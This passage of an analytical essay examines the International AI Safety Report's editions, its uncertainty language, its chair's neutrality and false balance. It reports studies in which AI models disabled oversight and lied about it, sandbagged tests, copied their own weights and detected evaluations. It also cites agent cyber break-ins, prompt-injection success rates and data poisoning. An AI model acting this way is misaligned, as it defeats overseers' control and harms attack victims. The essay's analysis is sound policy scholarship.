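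The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. Both figures fall within "unlikely", and the lower one also counts as "very unlikely". The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so an author would also have to decide which conditions to assume.

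The author would then need the number of experts and the spread of their answers, and the passage gives neither. A median of 20% could come from a group in which nearly everyone said 20%, or from one in which a large minority said 70%. The two medians look fairly close on their own, so the "low agreement" in the rewritten sentence rests only on the writers' statement that experts disagree.

Finally, the report must grade the evidence. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on work published before December 2025, reported that AI agents beat people at two-hour research engineering tasks but did worse at eight-hour ones. They called the evidence mixed and said there was minimal empirical understanding of how AI might speed up its own development, so a grade of "limited" seems fair.

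A strict IPCC author would probably still cut "unlikely", because confidence is not high enough to support a likelihood. That would leave "limited evidence, low agreement", which adds little to what Bengio and colleagues had already told their readers.

### Would fixed terms suit a young field?

The less strict version does improve on the original in one way. The typical forecaster in both groups thought the event improbable, but "Experts disagree" sounds like an even split.

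Fixed terms would also make it easier to compare editions. In 2025, Bengio wrote that "many economists" expected new jobs and rising demand elsewhere to offset job losses, at least in part. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues attributed much the same view to "some" economists. Economists may have changed their minds, or only the wording may have changed. A graded scale used in both editions would have shown which. If the report gave probabilities, people could also check afterwards whether they had been too pessimistic or too optimistic.

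The main argument against using numbers is that little evidence would support them. Climate scientists can draw on long records and physical models, but for many questions about future AI, the only number available is an expert's guess, and a different choice of experts would produce a different number. The numbers could also become outdated very quickly. If the 2025 edition had called test scores like those of OpenAI's o3 "very unlikely", the forecast would have been wrong before it was published.

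Mild words can also hide serious risks. "Unlikely" covers a one-in-five chance, which is high for an event like six years of AI progress happening in two. Bommasani reported a similar criticism of the IPCC, that because it seeks consensus, it tends to focus on expected outcomes it can quantify and may play down extreme ones. Bommasani added that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

Even so, Bommasani presented the IPCC's vocabulary as worth learning from because it can show disagreement "without forcing artificial consensus". But Bommasani did not propose that the Safety Report adopt it. Bommasani thinks the report should stick to synthesising evidence, and that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should form the consensus. The Safety Report could then pass on the results.

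Bengio does not appear to have said publicly why the Safety Report has no such scale, although the IPCC was its model. His foreword to the interim edition promised to treat disagreement "with intellectual honesty" and to dissect it. The introduction to the 2025 edition comes closest to explaining this. It says the report often "does not put forward confident views" because scientists were still working towards a consensus on the risks. The 2026 edition similarly warns that gaps in knowledge "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026).

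That is a good reason to avoid probabilities, but the report can still grade its evidence. The IPCC had no common guidance on uncertainty until its 2001 report, more than a decade after its founding, and its working groups still used the scales differently in the 2007 assessment. The group that studied ways to limit climate change, which relies heavily on economics and other social sciences, graded only evidence and agreement and gave no probabilities or confidence levels. The Safety Report could do the same for its main findings. It already describes the evidence and the disagreement in prose, so the extra work would mostly be applying the same grades to every chapter.

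## How did the treatment of contested risks change between 2024 and 2026?

The Safety Report does not use graded terms, so readers can follow changes in its conclusions only by comparing the wording of one edition with the next. All three editions cover loss of control, biological misuse and cyberattacks, which makes those passages easy to compare. The two Key Updates, short supplements that Bengio's team published in October and November 2025, fall between the full editions. The reason for a change is harder to identify, because the writers may have had new evidence, changed the report's scope or only picked different words.

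| Passage | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control: definition | Society can't "meaningfully constrain" AI agents | AI is outside anyone's control, with "no clear path" back | Regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" | Wording |
| Loss of control: evidence | Mathematical models and a few case studies | The same, plus tests of OpenAI's o1 | Laboratory experiments on recent models | Evidence |
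| Loss of control: expert opinion | Implausible, likely, or low-likelihood but severe | Implausible, likely, or modest-likelihood but severe | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention | Wording |
| Loss of control: likelihood | No agreed method for assessing it | Depends on how fast AI advances | "Uncertain" | Wording |
| Biological misuse | No strong evidence that current AI poses the risk | AI sometimes plans weapon production better than experts | Developers can't exclude that AI would help novices | Evidence, and a new burden of proof |
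| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI automates sophisticated tasks | AI manages tasks of low and medium complexity | Strong evidence that criminals and states use AI | Evidence |
| Bias, environment, privacy, copyright | Covered | Covered | Left to other assessments | Scope |
| Disagreement among contributors | On "several questions, minor and major" | The same | "High degree of convergence" on core findings | Wording |

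### Loss of control

In 2024, Bengio defined loss of control as a situation in which people could no longer meaningfully constrain advanced AI agents, even once it was clear that the agents were causing harm. The 2025 definition focused on the AI systems, which would "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". In 2026, Bengio and colleagues used a stricter definition in the main section, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, but kept the 2025 wording in the executive summary. Since the 2026 edition contains both definitions, the difference between them probably means little.

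More importantly, the section's scope narrowed. In 2025, Bengio distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions to AI and stop checking them. They stop because the systems are too fast or opaque to check, or because they trust the systems. Competition can push companies and governments into this even when they would rather keep checking. The 2025 section then concentrated on the active kind. The 2026 section mentions the passive kind only in a footnote, which refers readers to a section on human autonomy.

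The evidence changed most. In 2024 much of it came from mathematical models of idealised agents. Many of these agents would resist interference and gather resources, because doing so helps with most goals. Bengio warned that most of this work assumed a goal picked at random, whereas developers have a lot of influence over the goals of real systems. In 2025 he still used the models, giving the example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee, and which therefore has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. He also cited tests of OpenAI's o1 model that had found rudimentary forms of several worrying capabilities, including "scheming", which means pursuing a goal by evading oversight.

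By 2026, experiments had replaced the mathematical models in the section. When researchers told one model to reach a goal "at all costs", it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about this when confronted. Other models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. Bengio and colleagues added that models that behave like this usually fail in basic ways or get caught.

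The wording also quickly became stronger. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *First Key Update* that a "small number of studies" had documented models recognising that they were under evaluation and misleading the evaluators. Four months later, they wrote that models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests". The change reflected new evidence as well as a change of tone, since they cited tests of newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the AI company Anthropic.

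The description of expert opinion on loss of control changed with each edition. In all three, some experts consider it implausible. In the 2024 edition, others thought it likely, and a third group saw it as a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The 2025 edition changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood". The 2026 edition described only two groups, the second of which considered loss of control "sufficiently likely" to merit attention. None of the editions gives the size of any group, so readers can't tell whether opinion changed or only the wording did. Merging the groups also hides a difference that matters to policymakers, because someone who fully expects loss of control would now be in the same group as someone who puts the chance at 5%.

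The clearest case of rewording concerns a statement, signed by several hundred AI researchers, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In 2024 Bengio noted that they had signed it "without explicitly referring to loss of control". In 2025, although the statement had not changed, he wrote that loss of control "was among the concerns" that had led them to sign.

None of the editions gives a probability for loss of control, but the 2025 edition comes closest. Bengio reasoned that AI was unlikely to develop the necessary capabilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule it out. That was useful to governments, which could watch the pace of progress and adjust their concern. The 2026 section describes the timeline only as uncertain.

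Bengio and his colleagues explained the experts' disagreement about loss of control better in 2026 than in 2025. They traced it to different expectations about AI's capabilities, its behaviour and how people will deploy it. They also added the AI's environment to the main conditions for loss of control, and broke it down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. This addition is helpful because officials can restrict an AI system's permissions without first settling what it is capable of.

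### Biological misuse

In 2024 Bengio found no strong evidence that existing AI could help people make biological weapons. The few available studies did not clearly show that AI made pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did. Eight months later he reported experiments in which an AI system sometimes produced better plans for making such weapons than experts with internet access. In response, one AI company had raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium".

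The October 2025 update added a study in which AI models were better at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols than 94% of the experts tested. Bengio and colleagues also described new safeguards at three companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had introduced theirs because they could not rule out that their latest models had dangerous capabilities in this area, whereas Google DeepMind had done so because its model's technical knowledge counted as an early warning sign. A month later, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) said that all three companies had acted because their testing could not rule out misuse. The February 2026 edition has much the same sentence about "multiple" developers.

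New evidence explains much of this change, but the burden of proof also moved. In 2024 the question was whether anyone had shown that AI helps an attacker, while by 2026 it was whether developers could show that it doesn't. The same experiments can support both "no clear evidence that AI helps" and "we can't exclude that AI helps", so a reader who compares only the two summaries will overestimate how much scientists learned in between.

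A government has reasons to prefer the later test, since one successful attack could kill a great many people. But the companies' precautions are weak evidence about the danger itself, because they reflect companies' judgements about their own products, based mostly on their own tests. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues marked the sources for these judgements with an asterisk, which they use for research from AI companies, and noted "significant debate" about whether current AI would substantially help a realistic attacker. The executive summary of the 2026 edition has a narrower caveat, that it is hard to tell how much material obstacles still hold attackers back.

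### Cyberattacks

Nearly all the changes to the passages on cyberattacks came from new evidence. In 2024, Bengio saw no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. By January 2025, researchers had built AI systems that could find and exploit some vulnerabilities on their own. One system, with human help, had found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. State-sponsored groups were also exploring using AI to survey their targets.

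In the October update, Bengio and colleagues cited a forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more effective by 2027. They included the agency's definition of the phrase, 95–100%, so calibrated language entered the series through a quotation.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored attackers were using AI. It could not determine whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, since a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection.

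The 2026 edition's executive summary overstates one result. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. The October update calls these vulnerabilities "synthetic", and the body of the 2026 edition also makes clear that the organisers had introduced them. But the executive summary, which a minister is more likely to read than the chapter, says the system found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". No contest could measure that, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities real software contains.

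The most important qualification in 2026 was about autonomy. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of one intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical points. But Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. That was out of date by the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from a supposedly secure environment. In September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that uncontrolled agents had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks".

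### The narrower scope of 2026

The move to "emerging risks" removed the sections on bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The tables of contents show that it also removed sections on the concentration of AI research in a few countries and the market power of a few companies. Together, the six sections took up about 38 pages in 2025, or two-fifths of the chapter on risks. The section on the environment was slightly longer than the one on loss of control.

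Bengio and colleagues said they narrowed the scope because a careful assessment is most valuable where scientific understanding is thinnest, and because other bodies, including the UN panel, were looking at AI's broader effects. The second reason explains the cuts better than the first. In 2025 Bengio had listed scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs and privacy violations as harms that were "already well established". The 2026 edition still covers scams and sexual images but has no section on bias or privacy.

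The change moved the dispute about priorities to the UN panel without settling it. According to Xinhua, the panel's preliminary report has seven domains, including "security, systems and environmental implications" and "human rights, information and democracy". Bias and privacy could fit under human rights, but none of the seven titles mentions copyright. The handover also left a five-month gap between the Safety Report dropping these subjects and the panel's first publication in July. Tucker and colleagues then objected to the panel's choice of loss of control for its first thematic brief, a complaint about priorities that critics could also have made about the Safety Report.

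The specialisation lets a team of about 30 writers follow a few fast-moving subjects more closely than it could follow a dozen, and readers no longer have to weigh copyright law against biological weapons within one document. But a government that reads only the Safety Report now gets eight pages on loss of control and no section on the environment. It could easily mistake the omission for a finding that the environmental problem has shrunk, although nobody has found that it has.

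### Scenarios and forecasts

In 2024 and 2025 Bengio described the possible pace of progress as anything from slow to extremely rapid. The four OECD scenarios in the 2026 edition cover much the same range, but with enough detail for a reader to recognise which one is happening:

- If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can quickly do tasks that take people hours, but it still makes things up and needs detailed prompting and checking.
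- If progress slows, AI is a useful assistant that can run errands on a computer, but it lacks a robust ability to learn new skills.
- If progress continues, AI is more like an expert colleague. It can complete many professional tasks that would take a person a month, while people set the overall direction.
- If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and pursues broad goals by itself, though it still largely lags behind them at physical tasks.

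The scenarios present an old uncertainty better, but they add no new evidence about which path is most likely. Bengio and colleagues did check the previous edition's range against events, and found that developments since January 2025 had largely been consistent with its rapid trajectories. This evidence narrowed a disagreement, but only about the year that had just passed.

The forecasts were a new kind of material. Experts in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that AI would correctly solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. They also expected self-driving vehicles to remain in limited use in 2030. These forecasts can turn out to be wrong, unlike a statement that progress may be slow or rapid. But they are hard to combine with the scenarios, because a 75% score on FrontierMath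 could fit more than one scenario.

Bengio and colleagues also extrapolated the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. Agents could complete tasks that take a person 30 minutes about 80% of the time, and this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. Four more years at that rate would bring nearly seven doublings, to about 58 hours, or seven working days. The report itself projected tasks of "several days" by 2030. It warned that the test tasks are tidier than real work and that many jobs need a success rate well above 80%.

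The headline figure for the length of tasks AI can complete fell from more than two hours in the October 2025 document to half an hour in the February 2026 one, entirely because the February figure required a much higher success rate. The October figure was for tasks that AI completes 50% of the time. Readers of both documents could easily have missed this difference and thought that AI had got worse.

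The institute contributed capability forecasts to the report, but the section on loss of control has no forecast. In 2024 Bengio wrote there that scientists' opinions could not replace research on the likelihood of losing control. That caution is reasonable, but expert opinion is most of what exists on the subject, and a forecast would have been no less scientific than describing experts' views with words like "some" and "others".

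### From "we continue to disagree" to "a high degree of convergence"

Near the front of the first two editions, the contributors wrote in the first person that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". "About this Report" does not include that sentence in 2026. The 2026 introduction says only that contributors "differ on some points", then describes their shared belief in constructive scientific discussion.

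Bengio and colleagues say more in the conclusion (p. 146), where they write that contributors differ about how quickly AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and how adequate current safeguards will prove. But they report "a high degree of convergence" on core findings: AI is improving faster than many experts anticipated, there is much more evidence for several risks, and methods of managing the risks are improving but remain insufficient.

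The new version is more informative because it specifies what contributors disagree about. It also shows that their agreement is limited to findings about the present or the recent past, while all the differences are about the future. Two contributors can agree that today's safeguards are insufficient and still expect opposite outcomes if one of them thinks engineers will fix the problem in time.

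Better evidence may have produced some of the convergence, since there was more to agree on by 2026. But Bengio and colleagues reported no vote or survey of the contributors, so "high" is their own estimate. The narrower scope doesn't explain the convergence either, because they said they had kept the issues that "remain particularly uncertain", which should have produced more disagreement. The most likely explanation is a change of emphasis, with the agreement now placed after the disagreement and the passage moved to the back.

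### How quickly the text aged

The note on o3 by the chair, Bengio, in January 2025 was the first public sign that a yearly report was too slow. OpenAI had reported o3's results on tests of advanced mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, the last of which Bengio had thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, because giving a model more computing power for each problem seemed to overcome earlier limits. He also mentioned R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that month, as a sign that the cost of this method was falling.

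Bengio left the risk assessments unchanged, but footnotes in the key findings and the executive summary, including one on the pace of progress, referred readers to his note. In it, he wrote that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks from o3. A year later, o3 appeared in the section on loss of control, where its written reasoning during an evaluation included the suspicion that the task was a test.

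The Key Updates were the longer-term remedy. On the day the first one came out, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep pace with the field. One of the update's many examples was progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. Models from early 2024 answered less than 5% correctly, and by August 2025 the best models answered about 26% correctly.

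The second update dealt with safeguards. Skilled attackers who hid instructions in the material given to a model could, when given ten attempts, get past its defences about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could plant a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour. But the number of companies with published plans for managing severe risks had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12.

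The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025. In it, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI lacked "the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption". *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes two announcements made about a year after that cutoff. On 2 December 2026, the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had independently found flaws in some of the methods that secure internet traffic.

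The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because finding a weakness in an encryption method is different from decrypting a message. But an official who read in February that AI could not do this kind of work would have seen little reason to replace old encryption quickly, and by December it was bad advice to wait.

No Key Update seems to have followed the 2026 edition to correct such passages. Australian officials still counted only the two from 2025 when they revised their page, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), on 1 June 2026. So the Safety Report's latest account of AI agents predates the summer's break-ins, which the UN panel assessed instead in its September brief.

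## Are the chair and authors seen as neutral?

The UK government's rules require the Safety Report to be neutral on policy, but they do not require this of its chair, Bengio. He had the final say on the first two editions and led the third, and he is one of the world's best-known advocates of strict controls on AI. Most criticism concerns his many roles and the report's choice of subjects. There is much less evidence that he slanted its findings.

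### What Bengio argues in his own name

On 23 September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that the dangers of frontier AI are "real and imminent", though he granted that the future is uncertain and debated. He asked for frontier AI to be licensed, like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and for its developers to carry liability insurance. He also wanted developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it, and again before they release it. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, which must not prescribe policy. The panel's brief on the OpenAI agents is dated two days before he addressed the Council.

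Two weeks later, in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), Bengio asked AI researchers whether they wanted to be part of an effort that "may be pushing humanity towards the brink". He suggested LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, as an alternative, and added that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. The essay was therefore both a moral appeal and a recruitment notice for his own organisation. Within a week, he and Hinton had joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

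Bengio may no longer have been chair of the Safety Report by then. His last documented term ended on 31 March 2026, and *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) found no record of a renewal. But he was already campaigning during his first year as chair. In mid-2024, he wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that it is an "indisputable fact" that nobody knows how to make AI at or above human level behave as its developers intend. The essay repeatedly refers readers to "the report" for evidence, which makes it harder to separate the chair's advocacy from the assessment, though it also refers them to the report for the range of expert views on loss of control.

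Bengio sometimes says which role he is speaking in. When the 2026 edition came out, he told Transformer that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI, and he made clear that this was his view as a researcher (*Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’*). Someone who hears only the quotation on the news would not know he was speaking as a researcher.

### Overlapping roles and money

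Bengio also sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI Safety Institute. Kahl's essay is mostly about Bengio's links with Britain, two of which involve money.

In April 2025, the British government gave notice that it would pay Mila £720,000 for work on the Safety Report, without competitive bidding. The first reason it gave was the institute's "unique relationship" with the chair, Yoshua Bengio. Kahl accepts the practical case for the contract, since the report needed staff who answered to Bengio and Mila could employ them. Officials carried out the conflict-of-interest assessment that the law requires. When a minister was asked in the House of Lords to publish the assessment or a summary of it, he or she did not say whether the government would.

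The second is a grant of up to £697,756 to LawZero from the Alignment Project, a British research fund whose expert advisory board includes Bengio. The government said the board has no role in choosing which projects to fund. But it did not say, when asked, which interests the board's members had declared or whether any had stood aside. Kahl describes these as questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio, and notes that the grant goes to the organisation, not to him.

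LawZero's first $30 million came from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, according to Fortune (2025). Both are major funders of work on the dangers of advanced AI. Bengio has an institutional interest in how governments see the risk, because an organisation that promises safe AI has more to offer governments that believe ordinary AI is dangerous. But that interest probably isn't the source of his views, because he was warning about catastrophic AI in 2023, two years before LawZero existed.

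The rules require openness about contributors' interests. The 2026 edition gives LawZero as one of Bengio's affiliations, but its table of contents lists no declarations of interests from him or anyone else. According to Kahl, the UN assessed such declarations before it nominated its panel. A dispute still arose over the panel's links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Ahmed (2026) described in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

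### Who writes the report

Apart from the chair and government nominees, the main contributors to the 2026 edition are 33 writers and 24 senior advisers. This table sorts them by the affiliations Bengio and colleagues list and by where those organisations are headquartered.

| Affiliation | Writers | Senior advisers |
|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 18 | 21 |
| Think tank, non-profit or similar | 12 | 3 |
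| Government agency | 1 | 0 |
| Independent | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 24 |
| Based in the United States or Britain | 22 | 15 |

None of the writers lists an AI developer as an employer. As a group, they are much less international than the Expert Advisory Panel. Two-thirds work for American or British organisations, even though the US government no longer names a panel member. The governments of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda do name members, but no writer lists an African institution. China has one writer and two senior advisers.

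Sorting people by their views is harder, because most of the 57 are not known for a position on extinction. Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell are prominent among those who have warned of it. Two of the writers, David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, have argued that people could lose control of AI gradually, without a sudden takeover.

The best-known sceptics are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, a writer. They argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, whose effects will take decades to spread through the economy. Neither is a token appointment. Narayanan has advised on all three editions, one more than Hinton, and Kapoor has been a writer on both full editions. Another senior adviser, the economist Daron Acemoglu, expects AI to raise productivity much less than its developers predict.

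LeCun and Marcus are absent from the lists of contributors and reviewers. So are the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who consider talk of superintelligence a distraction from the harm AI companies do now. Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, professors at Bengio's own institute, Mila, co-wrote Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* in 2023, but neither appears in the 2026 lists. It is unknown whether Bengio invited any of these people, and the lists would not show whether they had declined.

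The sceptics who take part mostly disagree with Bengio about how fast AI will change the world. Several of those who are missing reject this whole way of studying "AI safety". The report covers disagreement about speed better than disagreement about the approach itself, and its choice of people may be one reason.

The writing team also changed between the two full editions. Of the 33 writers in 2026, 20 had not written for the 2025 edition. Those who left included Emma Strubell, who studies the energy use of AI, Chinasa Okolo, who studies AI in developing countries, and Deborah Raji, who audits AI systems for bias. The newcomers included two researchers from Forethought, which studies how the world might cope with extremely advanced AI, and one from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming.

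This fits a warning in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper on defining the field. It argues that if people define AI safety as the prevention of future catastrophes, experts on present harms will be left out of political discussion. Here, the specialists left the team when the report dropped their subjects. That is a sensible way to staff a narrower report, but it leaves fewer people on the team who are likely to object to the narrowing.

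### Companies as reviewers

For the interim edition, Bengio took no input from private-sector representatives, "to avoid conflicts of interest". But Japan's panel member worked for Sony, and the writers cited a lot of company research because companies produce much of the evidence. Bengio also invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition.

Companies began reviewing drafts in 2025. Bengio listed 14 companies in that year's edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The 2026 list had 18 and added OpenAI, but it did not include Zhipu, the only Chinese developer on the 2025 list. The UN panel gives industry a larger role. The UN's *Panel Members* lists employees of Microsoft and Google DeepMind as full members.

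Company reviewers can correct errors about systems that only they know well, but they also have an interest in how the report describes their products and safety tests. Nobody publishes their comments, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies mostly corrected errors or mostly sought more favorable descriptions. Meta employed LeCun when it reviewed the 2025 edition, so some of his objections could have reached the writers through its review.

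Civil society review has a similar weakness. Thirty groups reviewed the 2026 edition, and five of them each employed one of its writers: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI. Their staff may have reviewed chapters that their colleagues didn't write, but the list does not show who reviewed which chapters.

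### One added word in the disclaimer

According to the disclaimer in the 2024 and 2025 editions, the report "does not represent the views of the Chair". In 2026, the wording became "does not necessarily represent".

The earlier version was hard to believe if taken literally, because a chair who has the final say on the wording presumably agrees with much of it. The new version is more accurate because it allows for this, but it is less reassuring to a government that wants to cite the report without seeming to endorse Bengio. The word may have been added only because it is common in disclaimers.

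### Critics of the framing

Few named critics have called the Safety Report itself alarmist. The clearest case is Seoighe's complaint about its tone in 2024. LeCun and others who think the danger is exaggerated usually criticize companies, campaigners or Bengio personally rather than the report. One reason may be that its text is much more cautious than its chair. Its gloomier passages are also partly due to its remit, since a report on risks would be gloomy under any chair.

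Criticism from the other side is more developed. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, wrote *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) in response to the first full edition. His background is in system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to how people, organisations and machines interact, as well as to faulty parts. He found the report's main conclusions informative, especially the acknowledgement that the best available methods offer none of the quantitative guarantees expected in other safety-critical fields. But he thought this lack of guarantees should alarm policymakers into adopting an entirely different approach to safety.

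He argues, in part, that reliability and safety are different. A model that summarises medical records correctly 99% of the time is fairly reliable, but whether it is safe depends on what the hospital does about the other 1% and whether staff have time to check.

Bengio and colleagues listed Dobbe as an informal reviewer of the next edition. They also changed its third chapter from "Technical approaches to risk management" to "Risk management", with sections on institutional challenges and building societal resilience. It isn't clear that Dobbe caused this, but the change partly addresses his objection.

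Other critics object to the research field the report summarises. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that a focus on superintelligence pushes aside questions such as democratic governance. As evidence, it cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to alignment research and the British fund that later supported LawZero.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers and found that none named Black communities. The share that mentioned harm to people stayed near 11% while the field grew more than thirtyfold. A report that synthesises this literature will have the same gaps, however fair its writers are. The study also found that few of the papers dealt with catastrophic harm. Most described what a model does, such as producing a forbidden answer, rather than who gets hurt. The papers do neglect present victims, but the study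 does not support the idea that attention to catastrophe has replaced attention to them.

In his mid-2024 essay, Bengio responded to people who had asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks because the subject would "suck all the air out of the room". He wrote that democracies hold many discussions at once, and that nobody asks campaigners to drop climate change to protect the debate on child labour.

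The comparison works for public debate, which has room for many speakers, but less well for a report with one team and limited pages, where a section on one subject does take space from another. In the same essay, Bengio cited the report's coverage of privacy and copyright as proof of its breadth, but this doesn't apply to the 2026 edition, which dropped both subjects.

### Does advocacy cost a scientist trust?

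The closest evidence comes from climate science. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed each American participant one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for particular policies. His credibility stayed high for five of the statements, including a call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, and fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between the six groups.

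This suggests that people care more about which policy a scientist supports than about whether the scientist supports one. But the experiment tested only the public's view of one person. Officials deciding whether to rely on an assessment may be stricter, and a chair, unlike an ordinary scientist, has power over the assessment's text. AI scientists are also far more divided about the basic danger than climate scientists are, so a chair who takes a side is more likely to alienate colleagues.

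### Looking for bias in the text

Suspicion of a chair doesn't prove that the chair distorted a document. One way to look for proof is to compare what Bengio wrote as chair with what he wrote under his own name at about the same time. In his mid-2024 essay, he dismissed many of the arguments against worrying as "intuitions of people who feel certain that there is no danger". The interim edition, published that May, was fairer to the sceptics, presenting the view that loss of control is implausible as one of three expert positions, with no such remark.

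Some changes between editions do move closer to his views, notably the stronger wording in 2025 on the likelihood of loss of control and on the extinction statement. Neither change came with an explanation. The burden of proof on biological weapons also moved towards a standard he had argued for in 2024, when he wrote that people should have "very strong evidence" before deciding there is nothing to worry about. But AI companies had adopted that standard before this change, and the writers were reporting what the companies had done.

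The known errors do not all exaggerate the risks. The 2026 edition overstated the DARPA result, but it also understated the threat to encryption, which a team trying to frighten its readers probably would not have done.

The chair's influence is easier to see in the choice of subjects and writers, though that choice does not simply follow his preferences. Bengio told the Security Council that concentration of power is one of three global threats from AI, and he complained to Transformer that it gets too little attention. Yet the 2026 edition has no section on it, and the sections he cut included the closest equivalent in the 2025 edition, on market concentration.

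## Does reporting split opinion on extinction risk create false balance?

False balance means presenting positions as evenly matched when one has far more evidence or far more experts behind it. Even a chair with no opinions could mislead readers this way by giving two views equal space. The Safety Report could be accused of this because it divides experts on loss of control into groups but never gives the size of each group.

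### The newspaper study

The idea of false balance became prominent through research on climate reporting. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They searched for the phrase "global warming", found 3,543 news stories, and read about every sixth one, 636 in total. They classified each story by how it treated two questions: whether people were contributing to the warming, and what governments should do about it.

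Of the 340 stories that dealt with the cause, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human activity and to the claim that natural variation explained everything. Another 35% reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. The rest were split almost equally between stories that stressed doubts about the human contribution and stories that left those doubts out.

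Their yardstick was the IPCC, whose reports had found that people were affecting the climate. By that measure, coverage matched the science in 1988 and 1989, then departed from it significantly in every year from 1990 to 2002. By then, the issue had become political, and a small group of sceptics were regularly appearing in the news. The gap later closed. Maxwell Boykoff found that by 2005 and 2006 the same papers were no longer significantly out of line with the scientists, according to Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?*

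Few reporters have the time or training to work out which scientist is right, so it is understandable that they balanced their stories. Assessment writers don't have that excuse, because weighing the evidence is their job.

The second half of the study is less convincing. Of the 367 stories about what to do, 78% gave balanced accounts of cautious and urgent action. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory measures. The Inkstain blog post *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that coverage of the science was falsely balanced but objects that the study confuses scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. This is a good objection, and it also applies to AI. A report that records two views on whether to license AI developers isn't falsely balanced just because most scientists favour one of them.

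### No settled finding to measure against

The newspaper study used the IPCC as its benchmark, but there is no equivalent for AI and extinction. No scientific body has established that AI will cause extinction or that it won't, and the Safety Report can hardly be judged against itself.

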